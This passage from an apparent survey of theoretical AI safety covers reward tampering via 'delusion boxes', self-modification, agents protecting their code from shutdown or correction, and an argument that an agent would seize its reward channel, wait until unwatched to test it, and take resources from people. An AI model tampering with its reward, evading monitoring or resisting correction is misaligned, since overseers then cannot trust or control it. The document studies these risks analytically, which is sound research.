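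Wilkinson (2023), in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defends the premises of a related argument against objections from Russell and others. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that a general rejection of such gambles conflicts with three modest principles: preferences shouldn't run in circles, a gamble that is better in a very basic sense should rank higher, and any outcome could be better or worse than it is. But the positive case for fanaticism needs more contentious premises, so *Against Anti-Fanaticism* recommends a middle position in which an agent may have no preference either way. This leaves the problem unsolved for someone building an agent, because the machine must either pay the mugger or refuse.

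### Could the agent make itself immune?

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an advanced AI might change its own utility function so that giving in to the mugger is no longer worthwhile. In their example, someone claims to control the universe and threatens to destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless a paperclip-maximising AI hands over some resources. A probability as low as 10^−12 that the claim is true could be enough to make the AI comply.

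Miller and colleagues also state when such a change makes sense. The AI must expect to do better by its current utility function, other agents' treatment of it must matter to it, and those agents must be able to observe at least part of the change. The first condition fails if muggers would come regardless of the change, because the calculation that makes the AI pay also makes it want its future self to pay.

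Making the AI immune to mugging can help only by deterring muggers. Suppose each mugger demands 1,000 paperclips and threatens to destroy 10^30, and the AI gives each threat a probability of 10^−12. The AI loses 1,000 paperclips if it pays and an expected 10^18 if it refuses. Even if muggers leave the AI alone when they don't expect to be paid, immunity is worthwhile only if it deters all but about one in 10^15 of them. A single mugger who can't read the AI's code, or ignores it, is enough to make the change a net loss. With 3↑↑↑↑3 paperclips at stake, deterrence would have to be practically certain.

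Even if the AI could deter every mugger, remote possibilities could still dominate its decisions when nobody threatens it. Some of these involve changes to the AI's goals. For example, a hidden being might destroy paperclips whenever an AI edits its goals. Under the assumptions of de Blanc's theorem, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined, including the policy of adopting a bounded utility function. The AI's current utility function then gives it no basis for adopting the bound, so the designer has to choose the bound before the AI runs.

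## Why would an agent choose to deceive its own senses?

Capping an agent's rewards limits what a mugger can promise, but it doesn't stop the agent from giving itself the maximum reward at every step. An agent that controls the sensor or wire that delivers its reward can get a perfect score without doing its task.

### From rats to AIXI

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner ran an experiment in which rats stimulated their own brains. An animal with a wire in its reward circuitry is called a "wirehead", and AI researchers borrowed the word for machines. In the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Muehlhauser (2013) uses it for both the rats and the agents that Ring and Orseau studied.

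Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users could not rely on rewards to train it. Hutter was more hopeful in his 2005 book on AIXI. He expected that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it, but he thought AIXI would probably not hack its own reward feedback, because this was unlikely to help it survive in the long term. He compared this restraint to that of the many people who avoid hard drugs. His argument works only if the hack is dangerous, because AIXI values survival only as a way to get more reward and so has no reason to refuse a safe hack.

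### A program between the world and the agent

Ring and Orseau made the argument more precise by splitting the environment into two parts. The inner environment is the ordinary world, where the agent is supposed to do its task. The delusion box lies between this world and the agent's senses. It runs a program d, which turns the inner environment's output o′ into the observation o that the agent receives:

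o = d(o′)

Each of the agent's actions is a pair (d, a′), where d is a program the agent writes. The inner environment responds to a′ with an observation o′, and the box runs d on o′ to produce o, the observation the agent receives. For a reward-maximising agent, both o′ and o include the reward.

At first, d passes everything through unchanged. The agent could replace it with a program that leaves the camera image alone and sets the reward to 1, or with one that shows a finished bridge whatever the camera records. Ring and Orseau assume that the inner environment can't read the program, so nobody in it can respond to what the box does. The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have two parts, so it has to discover the box the way it discovers anything else in its world.

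### How sure does the agent have to be?

Using the box is a gamble for an agent that isn't sure the box exists. Let P be the agent's probability that there is a box, and let r be the average reward per step that it expects without using the box, in a world that has one. Rewards range from 0 to 1. Ring and Orseau compare a low estimate of the value of using the box with a high estimate of the value of leaving it alone:

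- **Using the box** is worth at least P × 1. The agent gets a reward of 1 at every step if the box exists, and at worst 0 if it doesn't.
- **Leaving it alone** is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1. The agent gets r if the box exists, and at best 1 if it doesn't.

The agent will certainly use the box once the first value exceeds the second:

P > P × r + 1 − P

P × (2 − r) > 1

P > 1/(2 − r)

| Expected reward without the box (r) | Probability at which the agent must switch | Odds that the box exists |
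|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 10 to 1 |

The agent switches later if it already gets a high reward without the box, because it has less to gain. With r = 0.9, the box adds only 0.1 per step, while a mistaken attempt to use it could lose the agent as much as 1 per step. The agent may therefore wait until the odds are 10 to 1. If it always got the maximum reward without the box, the threshold would be 1, and it would have no reason to use the box.

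Both estimates are unfavourable to the box, so the agent will switch at the threshold at the latest. It may switch much earlier if it can test the box without losing much reward. Suppose an agent plans 100 steps ahead and earns 0.9 per step from honest work, whether or not there is a box. It can try the box for one step, and if nothing happens, it loses that step's reward and goes back to work. Testing yields a total reward of 100 if the box exists and 99 × 0.9 = 89.1 if it doesn't, compared with 90 for not testing. The agent will therefore run the test once P exceeds about 8%, well below 91%.

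Ring and Orseau point out that the agent could still use the box even if, like Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposed Gödel machine, it could change itself only when it could prove that the change was an improvement. Using the box is an improvement according to the agent's own utility function.

### Goals and predictions

Even an agent without a reward signal can have a reason to use the delusion box. Ring and Orseau compare the reward-maximising agent with three others that differ only in what they score and how they weight the future.

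| Agent | Utility at each step | Weight on future steps | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | The reward received | Equal for a fixed number of steps | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations satisfy the goal (at most once), otherwise 0 | Halves with each step | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted the observation correctly, otherwise 0 | Equal for a fixed number of steps | Yes |
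| Knowledge-seeking | Higher when the history is less probable under its prior | All on one step, a fixed distance ahead | Not consistently |

The goal-seeking agent judges success by its observations. Suppose its goal is to build a bridge, and a particular sequence of three camera images counts as proof that the bridge is finished. The agent can program the box to show those images, which takes three steps and is worth 2^(−3) if the box exists. If actually building the bridge takes 13 steps, that is worth 2^(−13). The agent will therefore use the box once P, the probability that the box exists, exceeds 2^(3−13) = 2^(−10), or about 0.1%. If building the bridge took only four steps, the threshold would be 50%. The agent therefore needs less evidence that the box exists before it fakes the result of a harder task.

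This agent fails because its goal refers to what it sees rather than to the bridge. A utility function over a model of the world might avoid the problem, but the agent would then have to learn about the bridge through senses it can falsify.

The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 for each correct prediction, and it predicts with a universal prior. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining worlds by weight, so in a world with prior weight 2^(−1,000) the agent may make about 1,000 errors before it stops making them. The worlds that contain a delusion box have a larger combined weight than any one of them. If that combined weight is 2^(−50), Ring and Orseau's argument suggests that about 50 errors could be enough to convince the agent that it has a box. It then programs the box to output something trivial, such as endless zeros, and predicts a zero at every step, because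 it would risk hundreds more errors if it kept observing the world.

The reward-maximising agent can change its reward and leave the rest of each observation intact, so it can still see its surroundings. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which blinds them to the world. Ring and Orseau consider these two agents more like human drug users. This difference matters when something in the world can damage the agent, because a blind agent can't see the danger coming.

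### An agent that learns nothing from the box

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. The probability of its history is the total prior weight of the worlds that still fit that history, so the lower this probability is, the more the agent has learned.

Suppose eight equally likely worlds remain, all containing a box and differing in three yes-or-no facts. If the agent programs the box to show a blank screen, all eight worlds predict that screen, so seeing it rules out none of them. If the agent observes the inner environment instead, each fact it learns rules out half of the remaining worlds, and after three observations only the true one is left. Using the box can never reduce the total weight of the remaining worlds below that of all the worlds with a box, but observing the inner environment can bring it down towards the weight of the true world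 alone.

Orseau explains more simply in Muehlhauser's interview that an agent can't introduce new knowledge into its own observations, because it already knows what it would introduce. He suspects that knowledge-seeking is the only non-trivial utility function that an agent can't satisfy by faking its observations.

Ring and Orseau claim only that this agent will not use the box "consistently". It might use the box for a few steps to find out how it works, since this would also be knowledge. Their argument is about a non-learning version of the agent, which still scores each history by the learning agent's prior. They expect the learning agent to behave similarly but don't prove this.

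### What the arguments leave open

Ring and Orseau call their claims "statements" and support them with "arguments", reserving "theorem" and "proof" for stricter work. The arguments for the reward-maximising and goal-seeking agents are short calculations that hold if one accepts the set-up. The argument for the prediction-seeking agent is looser. As long as the box passes everything through unchanged, a world with a box looks exactly like the same world without one. The agent can't use ordinary prediction errors to distinguish the two, so it has to try the box before it can learn that the box is there.

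Ring and Orseau avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agent has already explored and assigns the box as high a probability as their argument needs. This is a substantial assumption for AIXI, because Orseau had proved that AIXI sometimes stops exploring too early, so it might never find the box. Even then, its designer would have little reassurance, because AIXI would be doing its task only out of ignorance, and a single accident could reveal the box to it.

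Using the box also carries no penalty and never fails. If using it reduced the reward by 0.2 per step, an agent that could earn 0.9 honestly would do better to keep working, while one that could earn only 0.5 would still switch. A designer could therefore discourage tampering by penalizing it or by increasing the reward for honest work. However, the penalty would have to exceed the gap between the honest reward and the maximum, and this gap is largest on the hardest tasks.

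### When noise looks like knowledge

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau proved that, for a certain class of horizon functions, such an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal by its own standard, meaning that its value approaches the best possible. AIXI has no such guarantee for reward. A knowledge-seeking agent also gives up nothing when it explores, because exploring is its whole goal.

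The proof covers only deterministic worlds, where every surprise rules something out. In a world with real randomness, the agent can be surprised forever without learning anything. Suppose a television showing static displays one of 256 equally likely patterns at each step. Each pattern makes the agent's history 256 times less probable, even if the agent knows exactly how the television works. Finding out which of two equally likely corridors is a dead end only halves that probability. The agent therefore prefers the television and may watch it forever. Orseau concedes in Muehlhauser's interview that this could well be called self-delusion.

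Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired the agent by scoring changes in its beliefs instead of the improbability of what it sees. The new utility is the information gain:

information gain = uncertainty before the observation − uncertainty after it

Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in bits. An agent that considers two worlds equally likely has 1 bit of uncertainty, and an agent that is sure which world it is in has 0. The corridor gives an information gain of 1 bit, while the television gives none because each random pattern is equally likely in every world the agent considers possible.

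Many observations mix information with noise. Suppose an agent stands on a tile that is equally likely to be empty or to hold a dispenser, which gives a reward 75% of the time. The agent expects a reward with probability 0.375. A reward shows that the tile holds a dispenser, which gives 1 bit of information. If there is no reward, the probability of a dispenser falls from 50% to 20%, which gives only 0.28 bits. The average gain is 0.375 × 1 + 0.625 × 0.28 ≈ 0.55 bits. The table compares this with the average surprise, which one version of the older agent maximises.

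| What the agent knows about the tile | Average surprise per step | Average information gain per step |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be empty or a dispenser | 0.95 bits | 0.55 bits |
| Certainly a dispenser | 0.81 bits | 0 |
| Certainly empty | 0 | 0 |

Even after the older agent knows that the tile holds a dispenser, it still gets 0.81 bits per step from watching the dispenser give out rewards at random. The repaired agent gets nothing more once it knows the dispenser is there, so it has a reason to leave if there is anything to learn elsewhere.

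Orseau and colleagues also showed that the repaired agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take and avoids traps it can't escape. An agent whose only goal was to predict its own future might jump into a trap where every observation is the same, because its predictions would then be perfect. The knowledge-seeking agent has no incentive to do this, since it would learn nothing more there.

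### Curiosity in a maze

In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter compared the repaired agent with two older versions in a simulated 10 × 10 maze. A single dispenser gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75. It looked the same as an empty tile, so an agent could recognise it only by its rewards. The agents planned six steps ahead by sampling possible futures, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 runs.

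The results depended on what the agents already knew. In one version, they knew the layout of the maze and only had to find the dispenser. Once they found it, it was the only unpredictable thing left, and the older agents stayed to watch it. The repaired agent had nothing more to learn, so every action was equally good and it wandered at random, which made it explore slightly more of the maze than the others. In the other version, the agents were uncertain about every tile. All three explored more, and the repaired agent did considerably better than the other two.

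One of the older agents also had a practical problem. Its utility is surprise, which has no upper limit because an observation can be arbitrarily improbable. The planning method needs a known range of utilities, so the researchers had to choose an arbitrary upper bound. The other older agent's utility stays between −1 and 0, and the repaired agent's information gain can't exceed its initial uncertainty, so neither has this problem.

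These simulations support the repair for noise but provide little evidence about the delusion box. The mazes contained only walls, empty tiles and dispensers, so no agent could falsify its observations. The claim that a knowledge-seeking agent would leave a delusion box alone still rests on the argument about what the agent could learn.

### Whose task does it do?

The main objection to the knowledge-seeking agent as a remedy is that it does not pursue anyone's task. In one run that Aslanides and colleagues illustrate, the repaired agent soon came across the dispenser. At step 172 it was still ignoring the payouts and exploring the maze, and by step 440 it had discovered more than 90% of the maze. This was excellent behaviour by the agent's own standard, but a designer who had built the maze for the agent to collect from the dispenser would have got almost nothing.

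Orseau (2014), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents*, treats this independence as an advantage. He argues that AIXI is an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent because it needs a teacher to define its tasks through rewards. But a teacher would have no way to direct an agent that doesn't need one. The agent's utility function also leaves out the side effects of its experiments, so it would run a harmful experiment if it expected to learn enough. It avoids traps only because they would stop it from learning.

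In a small world, a knowledge-seeking agent eventually learns everything it can and becomes indifferent between all its actions, as in the first version of the maze. It would then lose nothing by using the delusion box, and might do so by chance. This is unlikely to matter in a world as complicated as ours, where there is always more to learn.

A designer could combine the two kinds of agent, as Lattimore did with BayesExp. BayesExp normally maximises reward as AIXI does, but when the information it could gain exceeds a threshold, it follows the knowledge-seeking policy for one effective horizon before checking again. The threshold falls over time, so the agent keeps exploring while there is still something worth learning. This corrects AIXI's tendency to stop exploring too early, and the reward gives the agent a reason to do its task.

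But it also brings back the delusion box problem. BayesExp is more likely than AIXI to find the box, because in its bursts of exploration it investigates whatever it doesn't understand. Between those bursts it maximises the reward it receives, so once it is sure enough that the box works, it uses the box to set that reward to 1, by the same calculation that applies to AIXI.

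## What does an agent do once it controls its reward?

An agent that can set its own reward to 1 at every step has nothing more to gain from the world, but it may still have a reason to act, because it could lose that control if someone removed the delusion box or changed its code. The agents in the first half of Ring and Orseau's paper don't face this danger because nothing can alter them. In the second half, the environment can read and rewrite the agent's code. Orseau defends this change in Muehlhauser's interview by arguing that any real agent will run on a computer that is part of the world. He expects future general AI systems to face a huge number of attempts to crack and modify them.

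### When the world can rewrite the agent

Each action now includes a proposal for the agent's own code at the next step, along with a program for the delusion box and an action in the ordinary world. The environment sends back the code that will actually run, which may differ from the proposal.

Ring and Orseau compare the reward-maximising agent with a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 if it isn't. They argue that the two behave identically under these conditions:

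- The agent's code can only be the original or a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and makes the box output 0.
- Each observation has room for the true reward as well as the one the box outputs, so faking the reward doesn't blind the agent.

Both agents give equal weight to the same number of future steps. To show that they make the same choices, Ring and Orseau therefore only need to show that they get the same utility at every step. This takes two implications:

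1. **If the code is intact, the reward is 1.** An optimal agent programs the box to output 1. If it received less, it wouldn't be optimal.
2. **If the reward is 1, the code is intact.** Otherwise the simpleton would be running, and the box would output 0.

Suppose the designer wants a bridge repaired. At each step, there is a 10% chance that somebody permanently replaces the agent's code if it works on the bridge, and a 1% chance if it hides. Over ten steps, the agent can expect its code to stay intact for about 5.9 steps if it works and 9.5 if it hides. The survival agent and the reward-maximising agent both score the plans by these numbers, regardless of the bridge's condition, so both hide.

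Ring and Orseau mention that an agent could reach safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating with its environment. Their argument gives no reason to prefer any of these, and a weak agent might be safest if it kept doing its task so that nobody had a reason to interfere. The argument covers only an agent that already knows its environment, but Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would end up behaving the same way.

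The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents also want to survive, but using the box keeps them from seeing threats, so the goal-seeking agent may look for a safe place before it starts to deceive itself. The knowledge-seeking agent protects its code too, because it needs its intelligence to keep learning. It also has to find something new to learn.

Like AIXI, a survival agent may stop exploring too early. Ring and Orseau describe an environment in which one action deletes the agent's code for a single step and then restores it. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never tries that action again, even if the action later becomes useful.

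### The Simpleton Gambit

The second implication depends on what the simpleton does with the box. If it left the box outputting 1s, the reward would stay at 1 after the original code was gone, so the agent would have no reason to protect that code. Orseau and Ring examined a bargain of this kind, the Simpleton Gambit, in a companion paper, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011). The agent gets the highest possible utility if it agrees to become a program that takes the same default action forever.

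According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, an agent that maximises utility accepts the offer, but does very badly if the offer is false. Suppose a reward-maximising agent looks 100 steps ahead and expects 0.7 per step from ordinary work, or 70 in total. A genuine offer is worth 100. If the offer is false, the default action earns only 0.1 per step, or 10 in total. The agent accepts when the probability p that the offer is genuine satisfies 100p + 10(1 − p) > 70, or p > 2/3. It can't test the offer for one step first, because once it becomes a simpleton, it can't change its mind.

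The answer is less clear if the bargain changes the agent's utility function and not its actual rewards. Heinisch considers three agents whose utility function may change over time:

- One optimises its current utility function and acts as if it will always have that function. It has trouble predicting how the change would affect its own later choices, so Heinisch gives no firm answer for it.
- Another adds up the utility it will experience at each step, as measured by whatever function it has then. It accepts if the later gain exceeds what it loses now by its current function.
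- The last judges everything by the function it will have at the end. It always accepts.

A commenter on Heinisch's essay proposed a fourth agent, which uses its future utility function to predict what it will do but its current one to judge whether that would be good. Another commenter gave an example of how the two functions can differ. An agent sends two messages, each either A or B, and a program changes its utility function after the first.

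| Messages sent | Utility by the original function | Utility by the new function |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

If the agent ignores the coming change, it sends A and expects to send A again for a utility of 10. But the new function leads it to send B, and A followed by B is worth −1 by the original function. The fourth agent foresees this and sends B first, because its later self will then also send B, for a utility of 1. It also refuses the Simpleton Gambit, since a simpleton would do little for its current goals. However, if its current goal is to receive reward, and the bargain does deliver a reward of 1 at every step, this agent accepts too.

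### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved theorems about this kind of comparison. They assume an agent can replace its utility function or its policy (the rule that chooses its actions) at any step. Their example is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface. By entering a certain command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

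Suppose the agent has 100 games left and gets a utility of 1 for each win. It would win 60 games with its current utility function but only 5 after the change, because it would no longer care which moves it made. The three agents that Everitt and colleagues define value the options differently:

| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of no change | Value of the change | Choice |
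|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at the time | Current or future, with the same result | 60 | 100 | Makes the change |
| Ignorant | The current one | Current | 60 | 60 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The current one | Future | 60 | 5 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent changes its utility function to one that always returns 1, because no function can give it more total utility. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether it would then try to survive or not care whether anyone shut it down. They warn that in the worst case, it would care only about surviving to enjoy this utility and could be hard to stop.

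The ignorant agent doesn't realise that modifying itself will change its later behaviour. It is therefore indifferent to whether it modifies itself, and may damage itself by accident. For example, a Mars rover might drive into a rock and break its computer. Agents are usually ignorant in this sense if their design assumes that their actions affect only the outside world.

The realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself. The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent's current policy always chooses the best action by its original utility function, and it considers switching to a policy that would act worse after some possible percept. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so switching has lower expected utility than keeping the current policy. It therefore adopts only policies that also choose the best action, and the same reasoning applies at each later step. The designer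 doesn't have to penalise self-modification, so the agent remains free to make useful changes such as speeding up its code.

This theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to the information that goes into it. Everitt and colleagues point out that their chess agent might still alter the chessboard program so that it reports a high reward without a win. A realistic agent whose utility function is the reward it receives will therefore still use a delusion box. It will also keep pursuing reward and resist any attempt by its designers to correct that goal, as the survival agent resists changes to its code. Everitt and colleagues list this resistance as the realistic agent's main risk.

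### What death is worth to an agent

Whether an agent defends itself depends on how it values its own end. A utility function that returns 1 for every history doesn't determine that value until someone decides what a history that stops is worth. AIXI's formula determines it through missing probability. Some programs in AIXI's prior stop producing percepts, so the probabilities it gives to its next percepts can add up to less than 1. If the only two possible percepts have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, for example, 0.1 is missing.

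Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that the agent dies. An agent that receives no percept can't take another action, because its policy needs a percept to respond to. The value formula adds up rewards only over percepts that arrive, so death contributes nothing to the sum. They proved that dying is equivalent to entering a state in which every later reward is 0.

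No outcome is worse than death when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and none is better when they lie between −1 and 0. Martin and colleagues proved that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death in the first case if some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are strictly negative, the agent chooses certain death whenever it can.

Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally has no effect on an agent's choices, since it lowers the value of every plan equally. But a plan that may end early has fewer rewards to subtract from. In Wyeth and Hutter's example from the beginning, action 1 gives 1 and action 2 gives 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction first. Subtracting 3 from each reward reverses the agent's choice:

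| Plan | Value with the original rewards | Value after subtracting 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 |

The agent now prefers action 2 because it is likely to end the interaction sooner.

Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire. An agent that receives them would have an incentive to destroy itself once it was capable enough, ideally before it became dangerous. They admit that a suicidal agent is also a safety risk, since it might not choose a safe way to die. The tripwire may also fail if the maximum reward is exactly 0, because an agent with a delusion box can give itself 0 forever, which is as good to it as death. Keeping every possible reward below 0 would restore the incentive to die, as long as the agent couldn't also change that limit.

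These results about self-preservation and suicide apply to an agent that already knows its environment. AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and it can never observe its own death. Suppose it initially assigns equal probability to a safe world and an otherwise identical one that kills it with probability 10% at each step. After surviving 20 steps, it assigns the dangerous world a probability of about 11%, and after 50 steps about 0.5%. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death eventually goes to zero along the path it follows, even if the real risk doesn't. An AIXI that survived many attacks might therefore defend itself less.

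This confidence covers only risks AIXI has taken. If it never jumps off a cliff, it gets no evidence that jumping is safe and may keep believing that a jump would kill it.

The missing probability could instead represent ignorance about what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter think this interpretation is just as natural, and they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match an agent's real chance of dying. A common alternative is to rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, which turns 0.6 and 0.3 into 2/3 and 1/3. After rescaling, subtracting a constant from every reward no longer changes the agent's choices. How AIXI treats death therefore depends partly on a choice its designer might make for mathematical convenience.

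### From testing the signal to guarding it

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent would discover through ordinary learning how to control its reward, and would then use ever more resources to keep that control. Wyeth and Hutter cite the paper to support the view that AIXI would seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward those creators chose.

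In the paper's thought experiment, a box has a screen showing a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent's past rewards fit two hypotheses equally well. Its reward could be the number on the screen, which is tied to the task, or the number the camera sees, which is just the signal. The agent can test which is right by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Because the reward comes through the camera, the agent receives a reward of 1.

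The argument from this test to a struggle over resources relies on six assumptions.

**The agent can think of the signal hypothesis.** Cohen, Hutter and Osborne assume that an advanced agent is at least as good as a person at generating hypotheses about its environment. One could object that an agent trained on a narrow task may have no concept of its own camera. A reasonable reply is that such an agent isn't advanced in this sense, and that people easily think of the signal hypothesis. But then we can't use the argument to determine which actual systems are advanced enough.

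The argument assumes that the agent plans rationally and understands the value of information. Training might instead produce a set of habits, or an agent that pursues something other than reward. Whether trained networks pursue reward is partly an empirical question. The argument applies only to agents that use data to learn what their goal is and then plan to achieve it, not to systems that imitate examples.

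**The agent has no strong bias towards the task hypothesis.** A small bias wouldn't stop the agent from testing the signal hypothesis, whether the designer builds that bias in or the agent finds the intended goal simpler. Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps left, expects 0.8 per step from honest work, and would lose one step's reward if the test failed. A successful test raises its total from 800 to 1,000, while a failed one lowers it to 799.2. The test is worthwhile if the signal hypothesis has a probability above about 1 in 250. Under a simplicity prior, the task hypothesis would need to be about 8 bits shorter to prevent the test, or about 18 bits shorter with a million steps left. Such a bias is possible, but nobody can assume that an agent will have it.

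**The test may be risky if people are watching**, since they might shut the agent down when they see the paper. The agent could wait for a moment when nobody would notice, and it has to succeed only once. Monitoring can still help if the agent expects it to be reliable. In the example above, if the agent would lose all 800 of its remaining reward when the test failed, the test is worthwhile only if the signal hypothesis has a probability above 80%.

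**A way to take lasting control probably exists.** Cohen, Hutter and Osborne assume that an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument could rule out. Even an agent that can only print text could persuade people to act or instruct other machines, so limited outputs don't guarantee safety. But the lack of an impossibility proof is only weak evidence that a successful plan exists in any particular case.

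**The agent can beat less skilled opponents if winning is possible.** People could try to take back control of the reward, so the agent would have to defeat them or stop them from interfering. But greater skill doesn't guarantee victory if the agent starts with far fewer resources, and people may also have other AI systems on their side. The agent could cooperate until its position was strong enough. How much this helps depends on whether people notice what it is doing and limit its access in the meantime.

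If all six assumptions hold, the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step and can do better only by making that reward more secure. Suppose it has a million steps left and a 1% chance of losing everything at the start. Reducing that chance to 0.5% adds 5,000 to its expected total reward, and reducing it again to 0.25% adds another 2,500. Each improvement is worth less than the one before, but the agent has no other use for its resources, so it would keep taking more, including the energy that people need to grow food.

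This last step also assumes that taking resources is safe. If trying to reduce the risk from 0.5% to 0.25% had a 1% chance of provoking a successful attack, the agent would do better to stop. It might leave people alone as long as they were strong enough to make a conflict risky.

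## Do trained systems tamper with their reward?

The theory so far and Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument both assume that an agent chooses actions for the reward it expects. Engineers rarely program an agent that way. They train a neural network by using the reward to adjust its weights, which doesn't guarantee that the network will pursue reward. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that it usually won't.

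### Does training on reward make an agent pursue it?

Turner's argument covers policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which make an action more likely in similar situations if a high reward followed it. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its network is processing information about rubbish, bins and distances, so each update strengthens those computations. The robot may later learn what the button does, but if its network steers it towards putting rubbish in bins, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead.

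Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Tampering or hacking alone does not meet this definition, because an agent might change its reward by accident or exploit a flaw in its task out of habit.

Turner accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward, since its formula explicitly maximises reward, but he doubts that any system trained by reinforcement learning becomes more like AIXI as it improves. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will end up with the best policy for its reward, but they require it to explore every option, and a real agent that tried everything even once would soon destroy itself.

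Turner argues that selecting networks that collect a lot of reward doesn't have to make reward their goal. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but people didn't end up with that as their goal. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching the one red object around, training favours agents that seek red objects as strongly as it favours agents that seek reward.

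In the comments on the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered that reward and task rarely coincide so perfectly. Suppose a supervisor judges whether a robot has cleaned each of 100 rooms and gets five of them wrong. A robot that always cleans properly earns 95 rewards, while one that predicts the supervisor's judgment can earn 100. Training therefore pushes weakly but consistently towards the second robot.

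Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that the order of events matters. An agent might acquire the goal of doing the task from early examples, in which task and reward happened to coincide. Once it understood its situation, it could avoid any experience that would change this goal. Byrnes would still soften Turner's claim to "a trained agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward". *When is reward ever the optimization target* mentions that the writer Gwern disagrees more strongly, holding that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

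In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner moves some way towards his critics and considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022. He had argued that an agent would know nothing about reward early in training, so the updates couldn't strengthen thoughts about it. But a language model has already learned the concept of reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that ordinary training won't spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimiser.

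Turner seems right that calling a method "reward maximisation" tells us little about what it produces. Christiano's argument shows that training can push an agent towards reward, but only experiments can show how far it does so before training ends.

### A learner that fails although its objective is sound

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave small agents a reward they could tamper with and capped how much they could get from it. The agents learned with PPO in a simulated maze called DoorKey, where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal quickly earned a task reward of almost 1.

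The agents also had three needs, a bit like hunger, which they could relieve by seeing new views, picking up an object and opening a door. Each need started at 0.5 and grew slowly. Metoyer defined the agent's drive as the sum of the squares of its needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step, the agent received the reduction in its drive as an extra reward.

This extra reward can never add up to more than 0.75, because the total is always the drive at the start, 0.75, minus the drive at the end, which can't be below zero. For example, if the drive goes from 0.75 to 0.50, up to 0.60 and then down to 0, the rewards are 0.25, −0.10 and 0.60, which add up to 0.75. Discounting can only lower the maximum.

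Some agents also had a button that reset all three needs to zero. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, pressing it is reward tampering because it falsifies an input to the reward function. The first press can yield a reward of 0.75. Later presses only recover reward the agent lost as its needs grew.

The agents learned to solve the maze in 2 of 80 runs with the button and in 71 of 80 without it. In a second maze, KeyCorridor, they learned to do so in 0 of 20 runs with the button and in all 20 without it.

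The agents could have earned more reward by pressing the button and also reaching the goal. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75, however it uses the button. Metoyer computed routes to the goal for 200 layouts of each maze. At the settings where agents had the button, pressing it once or twice and also reaching the goal earned at least 1.46 on every layout. The trained DoorKey agents earned only about 0.70 to 0.72 on the same layouts, less than half as much.

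So the learner failed, although the objective was sound. An agent that knew its maze would have pressed the button briefly and then done its task, whereas the ideal agent with a delusion box has no reason to return to its task. Metoyer made this comparison after the experiments, and it assumes that the agent can see the whole maze. The trained agents saw only a small area in front of them, so the best policy available to them may have earned less reward.

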